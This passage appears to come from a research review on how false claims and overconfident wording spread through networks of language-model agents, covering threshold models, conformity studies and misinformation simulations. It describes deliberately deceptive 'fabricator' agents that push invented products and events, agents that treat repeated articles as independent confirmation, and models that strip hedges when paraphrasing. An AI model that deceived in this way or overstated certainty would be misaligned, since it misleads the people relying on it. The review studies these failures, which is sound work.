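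This complicates the hypothesis, which assumes that an agent that adopts a claim will then state it firmly. If new adopters mostly hedge, or write about something else, a claim may lose force at each step even if its original source was as assertive as possible. But agents can also pass on a post by liking or reposting it, which keeps the persuader's wording unchanged. The researchers found that agents that amplified a persuader's position had typically already moved towards it. The logs record each message and who saw it, so they could help to show how often these agents passed on the position in its original words, and whether that worked better than a hedged comment.

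### Why the densest network behaved differently

The *density* of a network is the share of all possible connections that actually exist. One of the five networks had a density of 0.65, compared with 0.10 to 0.26 for the others. This table shows the share of agents whose belief rose by at least 0.10, towards the persuader in favour of the statement:

| Model | One persuader, densest network | One persuader, other networks | Two persuaders, densest network | Two persuaders, other networks |
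|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

A single persuader moved between 22% and 52% of agents in the densest network and between 69% and 83% in the others. With two persuaders, more agents moved in the densest network than in the others, for every model. The researchers suggest that in a dense network, messages from peers drown out a single persuader, but when there are two, those messages reinforce whichever side gains an early lead.

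A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone in the densest network already agreed with the lone persuader at the start, because the researchers tied starting beliefs to network position. An agent that starts at 0.85 has to reach 0.95 to count as having moved, which might require assigning 70% probability to "strongly agree" and 30% to "somewhat agree". Many agents could have been fully on the persuader's side without counting as having moved.

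With two persuaders, an agent's starting belief depended on which one was closer. Most agents in a dense network are about equally close to both, so their beliefs probably started near neutral, with plenty of room to rise. If the model also tended to agree with the statement by default, many of those beliefs would have risen regardless of the network's structure. The reversal could therefore come from how the researchers assigned starting beliefs rather than from density. The experiment included only one dense network, so that network's other features could also be responsible. A proper test would need several networks at each density. The researchers propose random starting beliefs and artificial networks as next steps.

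### Assertiveness across a network

No published study appears to have varied only the firmness of messages, while keeping their content the same, across a network of language-model agents. Several have varied something closely related.

Abedini and colleagues used prompts to make the ordinary agents in groups of six more or less persuasive. Such a prompt can change an agent's arguments as well as its tone. Dhayalkar isolated tone, but only tested how a listener responded to one message. Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents as equations based on those measurements, so the agents couldn't rephrase a claim, drop a hedge or respond to a particular argument.

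Other experiments vary how easily agents change their minds. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines how groups lose facts during discussion, instructed some agents to revise their views readily and others to keep theirs unless faced with overwhelming evidence. This is closer to varying certainty than assertiveness, because how firmly an agent holds its views may not match how confidently it writes.

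Studies of how beliefs spread have mostly examined influences other than certainty. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) combines social reinforcement, the credibility of the claim, the expertise of the source and the agent's prior belief in one experiment, but doesn't list how firmly the message is stated among its factors. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* gives agents only numbers about their neighbours, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

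A modest change to CoevolveSim would fill part of this gap. The program already records how certain every agent is, so its summaries could include this, for example "three neighbours are sure that the statement is correct, and two think it probably is". In a second set of runs, the summaries could describe all five as sure, whatever their real certainty. The agents, networks and statements would stay the same, so any difference in the number of false beliefs at the end would come from overstating the neighbours' certainty. The agents would still not be reading one another's words, but the experiment would show whether exaggerated confidence can spread false beliefs through a whole network.

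## How many endorsements it takes, and how network structure matters

The branching model leaves out complex contagion, in which agents adopt a claim only after several peers endorse it. The pattern of links between agents can then determine whether the claim spreads at all.

### Threshold models

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described collective behaviour in terms of *thresholds*, the number of others who must act before a person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, so the number of people who join in is a poor guide to how easily the members of a group change their behaviour.

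The network scientist Duncan Watts applied thresholds to random networks in 2002. In his model, an agent adopts once a certain fraction of its neighbours have. If the fraction is 25%, an agent with four neighbours needs one endorser, and an agent with 12 needs three. Cascades fail in very sparse networks because there are too few links to carry them, and in very dense ones because a single endorser is only a small share of anyone's neighbours. This could help explain why a lone persuader moved the fewest agents in the densest of the five Twitter networks, although the starting beliefs there offer a simpler explanation.

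In 2007, the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy contrasted complex contagion with *simple contagion*, in which one contact can be enough. They argued that complex contagion spreads better where clustering is high, meaning that an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

Suppose 30 agents sit in a circle, each linked to the two agents on its left and the two on its right. Agents 1 and 2 accept a claim that the others will accept only after two neighbours endorse it. Agent 3 is linked to both, so it accepts. Agent 4 is linked to agents 2 and 3, so it accepts next. The claim spreads round the circle in both directions and reaches everyone after 14 rounds.

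Suppose every agent still has four links, but its neighbours are chosen at random. Agents 1 and 2 are still linked to each other, and each has three other neighbours. In about 70% of such networks, these are six different agents, so each hears from only one endorser and the claim spreads no further. With 1,000 agents instead of 30, this happens about 99% of the time.

If one endorser were enough, the claim would reach everyone in both networks, taking three or four rounds in the random network and seven in the circle. The random network would be faster because its random links lead to agents that haven't heard the claim yet.

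### When clustering helps a claim spread

Real thresholds are rarely so strict. An agent that usually waits for two endorsers might occasionally accept a claim after hearing from one. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) model this in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*. Each time an agent hears from an endorser, it adopts the claim with probability $p_1$ if it has heard from fewer endorsers than its threshold, and with a higher probability $p_2$ otherwise. Each adopter endorses the claim for *T* rounds and then stops.

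They compared circular networks like the one above with random networks that had the same number of links. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustering let the claim reach at least 5% more of the network in only 22% of the combinations of $p_1$ and $p_2$. In the rest, random networks did about as well or better. Clustering gave this advantage only when $p_2$ was at least 1.9 times $p_1$, and studies of people rarely find a ratio above two. The ratio matters because clustered links often bring a second endorsement to agents that have already had one, while random links tend to bring a first endorsement to agents that have had none.

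As in the branching model, a claim can spread widely on a random network if the average adopter persuades at least one more agent. If every agent has *k* neighbours, this requires a chance of adopting after a single contact of more than

$$p_1^* = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k-1}\right)^{1/T}$$

With six neighbours, this minimum is 20% if adopters endorse the claim for one round, but 1.5% if they endorse it for 15. Agents that keep repeating a claim therefore hardly need clustering to spread it. Two earlier papers, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) and *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?*, found that small departures from a strict threshold can give random networks the advantage.

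### An adoption curve for AI agents

All these models assume a rule for how individuals adopt. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Tathagata Banerjee and Nima Moghaddas instead measured how AI agents respond to endorsements and then placed the agents in a network.

Most of the agents ran on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Each agent read a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston" and was told that some number of its ten peers had accepted it and that the others had not weighed in. The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE, and the researchers calculated the probability of adoption from the model's scores for the two words. They repeated this for every number of endorsers from 0 to 10 to produce an adoption curve. They define the threshold as the number of endorsers at which the curve reaches 50%. A threshold of 9.4 means that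 the curve reaches 50% between nine and ten endorsers.

Weather forecasts suit this test because the model can't recall the right answer, and the researchers could make a claim less plausible just by changing the forecast temperature. Adoption stayed low at first, rose steeply and then levelled off. Less plausible claims needed more endorsers.

The number of endorsers needed also depended on who they were, the agent's persona and the background information it had. A plausible claim needed three endorsers if they were "professional meteorologists", but 9.4 if they were "people known for spreading rumors". Agents told to be credulous adopted even implausible claims after one endorsement, while those told to be sceptical never adopted any. A forecast of 22°C needed considerably more endorsers when the agent had read that Boston was having a heatwave or a cold snap.

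Banerjee and Moghaddas propose that plausibility, source and persona all work through coherence, their term for how well the claim fits what the agent already believes. When they varied all three together, the sum of the separate effects explained 92% of the variation in thresholds. Persona may account for much of this. If some agents almost never adopt the claim and others almost always do, persona alone will explain most of the variation, however the other two factors work.

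### Thirty agents in a network

The researchers then connected 30 agents, each with an average of six neighbours. At the start, about 12% of the agents believed that it would be 36°C, a claim near the border between spreading and failing. In each of 15 rounds, every undecided agent was told what share of its neighbours believed the claim, expressed as a number out of ten peers, and adopted it with the probability that the model gave. The researchers ran this simulation 100 times on clustered circular networks and 100 times on random ones.

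By the end, an average of 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones believed the claim, including those that started with it. The same test with Mistral 7B, another open model, gave 83% and 65%. With Qwen and claims about commuting times, the figures were 62% and 48%.

The layout of the circular network may explain how this happens. Once a block of neighbouring agents believes the claim, an undecided agent at the edge of the block has three believers among its six neighbours, all on one side. The program reports this as 5 out of 10. On a random network, an undecided agent often has just one believing neighbour, which the program reports as about 2 out of 10.

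In CoevolveSim, by contrast, Savcisens and colleagues found that network shape had little effect on consensus. One likely reason is that Banerjee and Moghaddas tested clustering with a borderline claim, where a few extra endorsements matter most. The 24-point gap is probably closer to the largest effect of clustering than to a typical one.

They also ran the simulation on networks in which a few agents have many links, with temperatures from 15°C to 60°C. The most plausible claims spread to the whole group, and the least plausible spread little. For claims in between, the same claim under the same settings could end with nearly all agents believing it or only a small minority. These runs differed only in random details, such as which agents held the claim at the start and which adopted it early.

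The averages for clustered and random networks may hide the same pattern. If every run in the clustering experiment had ended at either 100% or the initial 12%, averages of 67% and 43% would mean that the claim reached 100% in about 63% of runs on clustered networks and 35% on random ones. Clustering would then make runaway cascades more frequent without making them larger.

### Beliefs that outlast their source

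To find out whether a belief lasts, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve, which shows how the probability that an agent keeps a belief depends on the number of its peers who still hold it. They then added stubborn agents that always believed the claim, and raised these agents' share of the network in steps from 0% to 40% before lowering it again.

Implausible claims needed many stubborn agents to reach 100% acceptance, but acceptance then stayed at 100% even after the share of stubborn agents returned to zero. This dependence on history is known as *hysteresis*. The gap between the share of stubborn agents needed to establish a belief and the share needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claim, a forecast of 45°C.

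If this holds more generally, an overcertain agent only has to defend a false claim until the others have enough endorsements from one another to keep believing it. But the test made the belief easy to maintain. At full acceptance, every agent reads that it currently believes the claim and that all ten of its peers still do, and it sees no evidence against the claim. The result shows that a false consensus may persist when nothing challenges it, but not whether it would survive a correction.

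### How much comes from the prompt

The standard prompt in these experiments describes the agent as a reasonable person and adds, "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", with an exception for claims that are clearly false. An agent following this prompt would likely show a threshold ("enough"), an effect of the source ("trusted") and an effect of plausibility (the exception), so the individual results may partly show that the model follows instructions. The sceptical agents, whose prompts told them to be cautious or to give peers little weight, never adopted anything. Measuring the curve for an agent with no instructions about its peers would help check this.

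An S-shaped adoption curve is also weak evidence of a special threshold rule. Suppose an agent initially puts the odds against a claim at 64 to 1, and each endorsement halves those odds. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the claim is true is 11% after three endorsements, 50% after six and 89% after nine. If the agent adopts the claim with that probability, its adoption curve is S-shaped, even though it has only added up evidence from peers it treats as independent witnesses. It need not be conforming, which would mean moving towards the majority's answer because the majority holds it.

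Whether agents are adding up evidence or conforming to their peers, the effect on the network could be much the same, because a single endorsement has little effect and several have a large one. Telling agents that their peers copied one another might be the remedy if they are adding up evidence, but conforming agents might ignore that information.

The experiments have other limits. They used small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B, and the agents learned only how many peers had endorsed the claim and never read an argument. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied an agent that makes a decision after hearing from its peers. Its accuracy fell when more peers opposed the right answer, and also when those peers were more capable or argued at greater length. A threshold measured with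 endorsement counts alone may therefore not apply to agents that read each other's posts.

### Conformity in other models

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* suggests that the S-shape doesn't depend on Banerjee and Moghaddas's prompt. Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert gave each agent a previous answer, "yes" or "no", and told it what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. Their prompt asked agents to take their peers' responses into account, but didn't say that agents tend to go along with their peers. Both models tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, became more likely to switch as more peers disagreed, and the Gemini curves were typically S-shaped.

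Gemini generally became more likely than not to switch its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o mini reached that point at about 40% to 50%, so it could switch even when most of its peers agreed with it. These figures aren't comparable with the threshold of three meteorologists out of ten in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment, where the other seven peers were silent and the agent had no earlier answer. In the Gemini and GPT-4o mini tests, every peer that didn't disagree supported the agent's existing answer.

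Gemini's threshold also depended on the type of question and the direction of the change. It gave up a positive attitude towards green energy when 63% of its peers disagreed, but adopted one only when 93% disagreed with its negative attitude. For questions about beliefs, such as whether green energy is a good investment, the thresholds were nearly equal, at 69% and 68%. If a network experiment introduces only "yes" claims or only "no" claims, researchers could therefore mistake this asymmetry for an effect of the claim's content or of the agents' confidence.

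Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then placed Gemini agents in ten networks of 100 agents each and asked whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. On this question, an agent switched from "yes" to "no" at about 55% disagreement, but from "no" to "yes" only at about 95%. When 80% of agents started with "no", every network reached full agreement in every run, usually within four or five rounds.

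When 80% of agents started with "yes", network structure made a large difference. A lattice, where agents link only to those nearby, reached full agreement in all ten runs. The fully connected network and the most clustered one never did. In the fully connected network, every "no" agent saw about 80% of the others disagree, which wasn't enough to change its mind, so probably no one switched. In a lattice, the mix of neighbours varies by chance, and some "no" agents would have seen almost nothing but "yes". Clustering alone can't explain the result, because the lattice is highly clustered too. With only ten runs per condition, the exact success rates are uncertain, but structure seems to matter most when the opposing forces are close to balanced. Banerjee and Moghaddas's borderline forecast fits that pattern.

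In a November 2026 paper in *npj Complexity*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues gave five language models the same tasks that human volunteers had completed in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people chose between energy policies after learning how many others supported each. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their contacts already used. The models generally needed fewer endorsements than people did to adopt an option.

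The researchers then used these thresholds in 155,520 simulations on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. As they replaced more people with AI agents, more of the network ended up adopting, and even a fairly small share of agents made a difference. The simulations were calculated from survey-style answers, so no agent persuaded a real person. Following others also makes sense for a messaging app, which is more useful if friends have it, so lower thresholds there don't necessarily mean that the models would accept a false claim more readily than people would.

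### Larger groups

If conformity changes with group size, results from five or 30 agents may not hold for thousands. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia let agents choose repeatedly between two options in groups of different sizes. Agents tended to follow the majority, but less so as groups grew, and above a certain size the group could no longer reach agreement. For the most capable models, that limit was above the usual size of informal human groups.

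In a test of nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, each agent's behaviour depended on both the majority opinion in its group and the model's own leaning towards one side, according to PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) show in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size can even change which side wins. Their agents met in pairs, each chose one of two words, and they scored points if the words matched. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities.

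Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference agents had alone, sometimes created one where there had been almost none, and sometimes reversed the existing one. Llama agents, for instance, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until the same word won every time the group reached agreement. This took only two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

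Results from small simulations may therefore not hold in larger ones. Among 30 agents, a claim may succeed in some runs and fail in others, but among thousands it might always succeed or always fail. Wording that makes a false claim somewhat more likely to succeed in a small group could then have no effect in a large one, or could change the result from certain failure to certain success. However, the experiment by Flint and colleagues rewards agreement, and neither word is true or false, so agents trying to answer correctly might behave differently.

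### Separating peers from the model's own leaning

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), Brockers and colleagues separated the influence of peers from the influence of the model's own opinions, which Probine's team also measured. They had several language models discuss 12 questions, on topics from climate change to music, and fitted statistical models to the changes in opinion.

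Besides the effect of interaction, the study measured three biases. Topic bias pulls agents towards the model's default opinion. Agreement bias makes them agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. Anchoring bias favours the view of the agent that speaks first. Opinions tended to converge quickly on a position that depended on the model, and the influence of interaction faded over time.

Each bias could be mistaken for an agent's persuasiveness. For example, if the agent that introduces a false claim always speaks first, anchoring could give the claim an advantage unrelated to that agent's certainty. Banerjee and Moghaddas's design partly addresses the problem by measuring adoption with no endorsers as well as with ten, since a general tendency to agree would show up even with none. Reversing the claim, to "Tomorrow it will not be 36°C in Boston", would test for this tendency more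 directly.

Brockers and colleagues also fine-tuned models to hold particular opinions. This moved the models' default towards the trained opinion, but interaction also tended to influence them more afterwards. Experimenters who fine-tune agents to be overcertain should therefore remeasure the adoption curve. Otherwise they might attribute a larger cascade to overcertainty when the agents had just become easier to influence.

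### Work teams, where one message can be enough

Agents that divide a task among themselves are supposed to build on each other's work, so they may accept a claim without waiting for a second endorsement. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted one false claim into teams of agents and tracked how many agents adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the claim if it repeated the claim or based its work on it, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it.

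They describe the spread with a model of simple contagion. In each round, every agent that has adopted the claim has a separate chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and one success is enough. If $s_j$ is the probability that agent *j* has adopted the claim, the chance that agent *i* adopts it from the agents it reads is

$$1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - \beta s_j\bigr)$$

The teams had four layouts:

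| Layout | Agents relying on the claim at the end | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 100% | 0.67 |
| Layers that pass work along a chain | 92% | 0.92 |
| Layers with extra sideways links | 82% | 0.85 |
| Mesh, with no central agent | 98% | 0.37 |

The claim reached most of the team in every layout, and agents almost never dropped it, with an estimated chance of at most 2.5% per round. The model fits the observed growth closely, but this doesn't prove that one contact is enough, because a threshold model can also produce a curve that rises and levels off. The chain layout is better evidence that one contact is enough. If each agent reads only the output of the agent before it, a threshold of two contacts would stop the claim at the first step, yet 92% of agents ended up relying on it.

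These results are compatible with the S-shaped curves, because repeating a colleague's claim to get a job done is different from accepting it when asked for an opinion. But they mean clustering, which matters for borderline claims in a discussion, may be nearly irrelevant in a work team. How far a claim spreads there depends on how many agents read the source, directly or through others.

### How firm wording could lower the threshold

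None of these experiments measured an adoption curve for firm and hedged endorsements of the same claim. Firm wording could plausibly work as a reliable source does, by making each endorsement count for more. Suppose that agents add up endorsements as in the Bayesian example. If the initial odds against a claim are *O* to 1 and each endorsement divides them by *r*, the threshold is

$$\theta = \frac{\ln O}{\ln r}$$

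With *O* at 64 and *r* at 2, the threshold is six endorsers. The threshold falls to three if firm wording raises *r* to 4, and rises to slightly more than ten if hedging lowers *r* to 1.5. An overassertive agent would therefore have as much influence as two or three cautious ones, whether or not it had better evidence.

Lowering the threshold, the number of endorsements an agent needs before it accepts a claim, could have no effect on how far the claim spreads or could let it reach the whole network. In the circle of 30 agents, an undecided agent next to a block of believers hears from exactly two of them, so the claim stalls at a threshold of four or three but spreads all the way round at two. On a random network, the important change is from two to one, because a single endorsement is then enough and the claim spreads as a simple contagion rather than a complex one, without needing clustering.

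Firm wording might also matter well below the threshold, because agents in a network get many chances to adopt a claim. Suppose it raises the chance of adopting after a single endorsement from 1% to 5% per round. Over 15 rounds, the chance that one persistent neighbour persuades an agent rises from 14% to 54%. In the model by Wan and colleagues, a claim can spread widely on a random network if the chance per round is above 1.5%, assuming agents have six neighbours and keep endorsing for 15 rounds. The increase from 1% to 5% would cross that level. An experiment that compared only the 50% points of two adoption curves would miss this effect.

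The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Firm wording might raise some models' thresholds, since Dhayalkar's simulated groups mostly believed a claim less when messages were assertive. It would probably not affect agents like the sceptical ones, which didn't adopt a claim however many peers endorsed it.

Measuring this would take little computing time. Banerjee and Moghaddas ran a full set of measurements and simulations for one model and one type of claim in about an hour on a single graphics processor. Their prompt states that some number of peers "have already accepted this as true". An experimenter could instead write in one version that these peers are certain it is true, and in another that they think it is probably true. To test the hypothesis about false beliefs, though, the experimenter would have to replace the forecasts with claims whose answers are known, because nobody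 can yet tell whether a forecast of 36°C in Boston tomorrow is wrong.

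## Simulations seeded with false claims, and attempts to correct them

Several simulations have tracked claims that their designers knew to be false. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* reports the most detailed of these and takes its theme from the *Mandela effect*, in which many people share the same false memory. The effect is named after the false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison.

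### Invented claims on a searchable web

The researchers prepared 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a Xiaomi fitness band called Rowan and an Amazon division called Project Bindweed. Each network had six agents. One, the *fabricator*, had instructions to advocate its claim "confidently" and never change its mind. The other five, which the researchers call honest, had no instructions to take either side.

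The fabricator acted first. It sent a message to its neighbours and published an article on a simulated web, which until then held only real pages that didn't mention the invented thing. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent:

1. searched the web for the claim and saw the top three results
2. read its neighbours' latest messages and its own private notes, then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, with a short public explanation
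3. rewrote its notes
4. published an article, if it was the fabricator or had accepted the claim.

An honest agent that accepted the claim therefore added to the evidence that others would find. The researchers ran ten models on three layouts: everyone linked, a tree, and two communities. This table shows six of the models, averaged over the layouts:

| Model | Claims accepted without any contact or search | Acceptance by honest agents after ten rounds |
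|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Across all ten models and three layouts, final acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%. For most models, the layout made little difference to it.

Most of the acceptance seems to have come directly from the fabricator's articles, even though the result looks like a cascade. The researchers tested each source of information separately, using Qwen3-8B agents in a fully linked network. Agents that could only search the web accepted 85.0% of the claims, those that could only read messages accepted 27.5%, and those that had only their notes accepted 6.6%. When agents had all three sources but the honest ones never published, acceptance was 83.1%, close to the usual 84.4%. In a further test without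 any interaction, acceptance was 88.1% when just one of ten search results was a fabricated article. Every agent could find the fabricator's articles directly, which helps explain why the network's layout mattered so little.

Acceptance could depend heavily on which model wrote the article. Claude Opus 5 agents in a fully linked network accepted 47.2% of the claims from a fabricator running on the same model. With a Qwen3-8B fabricator and a sample of 100 claims, they accepted 10.0%. The same change reduced acceptance from 52.3% to 30.6% for GPT-5.5 agents but raised it from 64.7% to 81.2% for Llama 3.1 8B agents. The fabricators' texts may have differed in assertiveness, in the quality of their arguments or in how closely they matched the reader's own style. The researchers didn't measure any of these, and they told every fabricator to be confident, so there are no hedged articles for comparison.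 They also recorded only whether agents accepted a claim, rejected it or were uncertain, so the results don't show how sure the agents became.

The experiment had no true claims either, which is a serious gap because trusting a search result is often sensible. On the real web, an agent that accepts any ordinary product with an article about it would usually be right. That policy could explain why Qwen agents accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims. It can't easily explain why they accepted 82.4% of the claims labelled impossible, although some of those are less absurd than their label implies. One is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number and claimed that no larger one exists. An agent could accept that someone published such a paper without believing its conclusion.

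### After the fabricator leaves

In another set of runs, the fabricator stopped before round 5. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Fabricators that stayed active gained at most another 2.6 points.

Accepted claims also affected a later task. After the main runs, the researchers asked honest agents for three recommendations, such as fitness bands to buy. Depending on the model and on whether the agents searched again, 13% to 76% of the answers included the invented item.

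Banerjee and Moghaddas had also found that a consensus could outlast the stubborn agents that created it, but their agents had only each other's beliefs to rely on. Here, the fabricated articles stayed online. An agent that forgot everything could find them again and would probably accept the claim again, since agents with web search but no memory accepted just as many claims. The result therefore shows that false evidence lasts, but not that agents cling to false beliefs, as overcertainty would lead them to do. Removing the articles along with the fabricator would show whether agents keep the beliefs without that evidence.

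### Rumours in larger networks

In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) used networks of 100 or 168 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. They seeded four rumours, including that someone had found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone and that three ales a day can heal cancer. In each of 500 steps, one agent read the posts it had received, wrote a new one for its friends and updated its belief in each rumour. The rumours reached between 0% and 83% of the agents.

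All four rumours spread widely when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. None spread far when the starting agents and the agents who posted were chosen at random. Spread also depended on the agents' personas, which specified how willing each agent was to accept rumours. Of the four networks, a sparse small-world network was the most susceptible, with up to half of its agents affected. Rumours spread less in a dense network taken from Facebook, which the researchers attribute to agents hearing from more varied sources. But each simulation ran for 500 steps, so the 168 Facebook agents had an average of three turns each, compared with five in the other networks.

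A larger problem is that every prompt listed all four rumours so that the agent could rate them. An agent could start to believe the dinosaur rumour even if no friend had mentioned it. Contact must have played some part, because the results depended so much on who posted, but without a control group of isolated agents, nobody can say how large that part was. The program stored beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, but the published results give only the share of agents affected. They include no measure of wording and no true claims.

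### How facts and hedges disappear in retelling

A claim can also change as it passes through a network. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten real news articles down chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which rewrote the version it received. The agents had 21 different personas, such as a young parent, a religious leader or a medical expert. After every rewrite, another model checked whether a reader could still recover ten facts from the original.

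When all the agents in a chain had the same persona, an average of more than three facts were missing in 66 of 210 chains, compared with 179 of 210 when the chains mixed personas. Chains of young parents lost the most facts, 5.5 on average, while those of medical experts, investigative journalists and neutral news agencies lost fewer than two. In the worst chains, most of the losses occurred within about ten rewrites.

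Mixed chains may have done worse because each included at least two of the eight personas that had averaged more than three missing facts in their own chains. No persona could appear more than twice among a mixed chain's 30 agents, so each chain contained at least 15 of the 21 personas, and at most six were missing. Once one agent drops a fact, later agents have difficulty restoring it because they see only the latest version.

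Maurya and colleagues call an average of more than three missing facts "propaganda". But they score an omitted fact the same as a false one, so a short, accurate summary could also be labeled propaganda. They didn't measure hedges or certainty, and they had no false articles to compare with the true ones.

Hedges are especially easy to lose because a sentence still looks complete without them. Suppose an agent writes that a drug "may relieve coughs, according to one small study". The next agent shortens this to "a study found that the drug relieves coughs", and a third writes "the drug relieves coughs". Each version resembles the one before, but someone who reads only the last cannot tell that the first was hedged. This can happen even if no agent is more confident than the first.

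Belem and colleagues, who had found that models tend to express more certainty when they paraphrase, also had models rewrite their own output five times. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of permanently removing a hedge, 67% would be more certain after five, so the loss of hedges seems to slow down. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. In one radiology example, a report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for something on a scan, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

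Rewriting in the style of a newspaper usually made the problem worse. When models wrote up scientific findings as news, they changed the certainty of 44% to 75% of them, compared with 24% for journalists writing about the same findings. This comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information.

A model's own opinion of a claim was almost unrelated to how it changed the claim's certainty. An agent may therefore overstate claims just by rewriting what it reads, even if it isn't too certain of them itself. But the experiment had no readers whose beliefs could change, and it used real findings and reports, so it doesn't show whether losing hedges helps false claims more than true ones.

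The Mandela-effect study gives two examples of agents losing their doubts after seeing a claim repeated. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent was at first uncertain about Project Bindweed because only one source mentioned it. One round later, it found a second article with the same claim, counted the two as independent confirmation, and published its own article stating that the division exists. A GPT-5.5 agent did much the same with the Rowan fitness band after reading three articles, all by the fabricator or by agents that had accepted the fabricator's claim. However, agents had instructions to state the claim directly and be convincing when writing articles, which partly explains why their articles expressed no doubt.

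### Misinformed agents with no aim to persuade

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups without a fabricator. Three agents discussed a question under the same instructions, but some had read a false passage. The tests used three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and questions about common sense, morality and facts.

A false passage relevant to the question reduced a lone agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. A relevant true passage raised accuracy, while irrelevant or empty passages usually changed it by no more than 6 points. Among false passages written in eight styles, such as rumour, clickbait and propaganda, no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third. This suggests that content matters much more than style, although none of the comparisons isolated the effect of firm versus hedged wording.

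The misinformed agents weren't unusually persuasive in groups either. An uninformed agent that disagreed with a peer was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer was misinformed. The false answer spread because misinformed agents disagreed with their peers far more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents. Peers that disagreed with the misinformed agent also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of the time) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

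This is one of the few group experiments that compare false information with true information. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage caused only 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none. True information may spread more easily because the other agents already lean towards the right answer. Overassertive wording might weaken that advantage, but Becker and colleagues did not record how certain the agents were or how firmly they worded their answers.

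With one misinformed agent, discussion never did significantly better than a majority vote among three agents that had answered separately, and on the moral questions it did 7 to 12 points worse. A group can therefore seem to resist misinformation just because the misinformed agents are outnumbered.

### True fragments and unsupported conclusions

Agents can also reach an unsupported conclusion when everything they read is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used material from Twitter about six news events, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. A model selected and arranged accurate posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. For example, some posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began, and others reported that he had died. An agent concluded that he was the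 first victim, which the posts didn't establish.

Across 1,090 rumours, the acceptance rate exceeded 65% for 12 of the 14 models tested. Each agent first reported what it thought had happened and how confident it was, and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. In 56 of 84 combinations of model and event, the agent reported confidence of 80% or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs.

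That result is less clear evidence of overconfidence than it seems. The confidence score refers to the agent's own account, which it gave before seeing the rumour. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so some may have been true.

Further review didn't solve the problem. When five agents voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that read the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five agents had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence. The experiment ended after this one round of review, so it doesn't show how far these conclusions would spread through a network.

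### Which corrections worked

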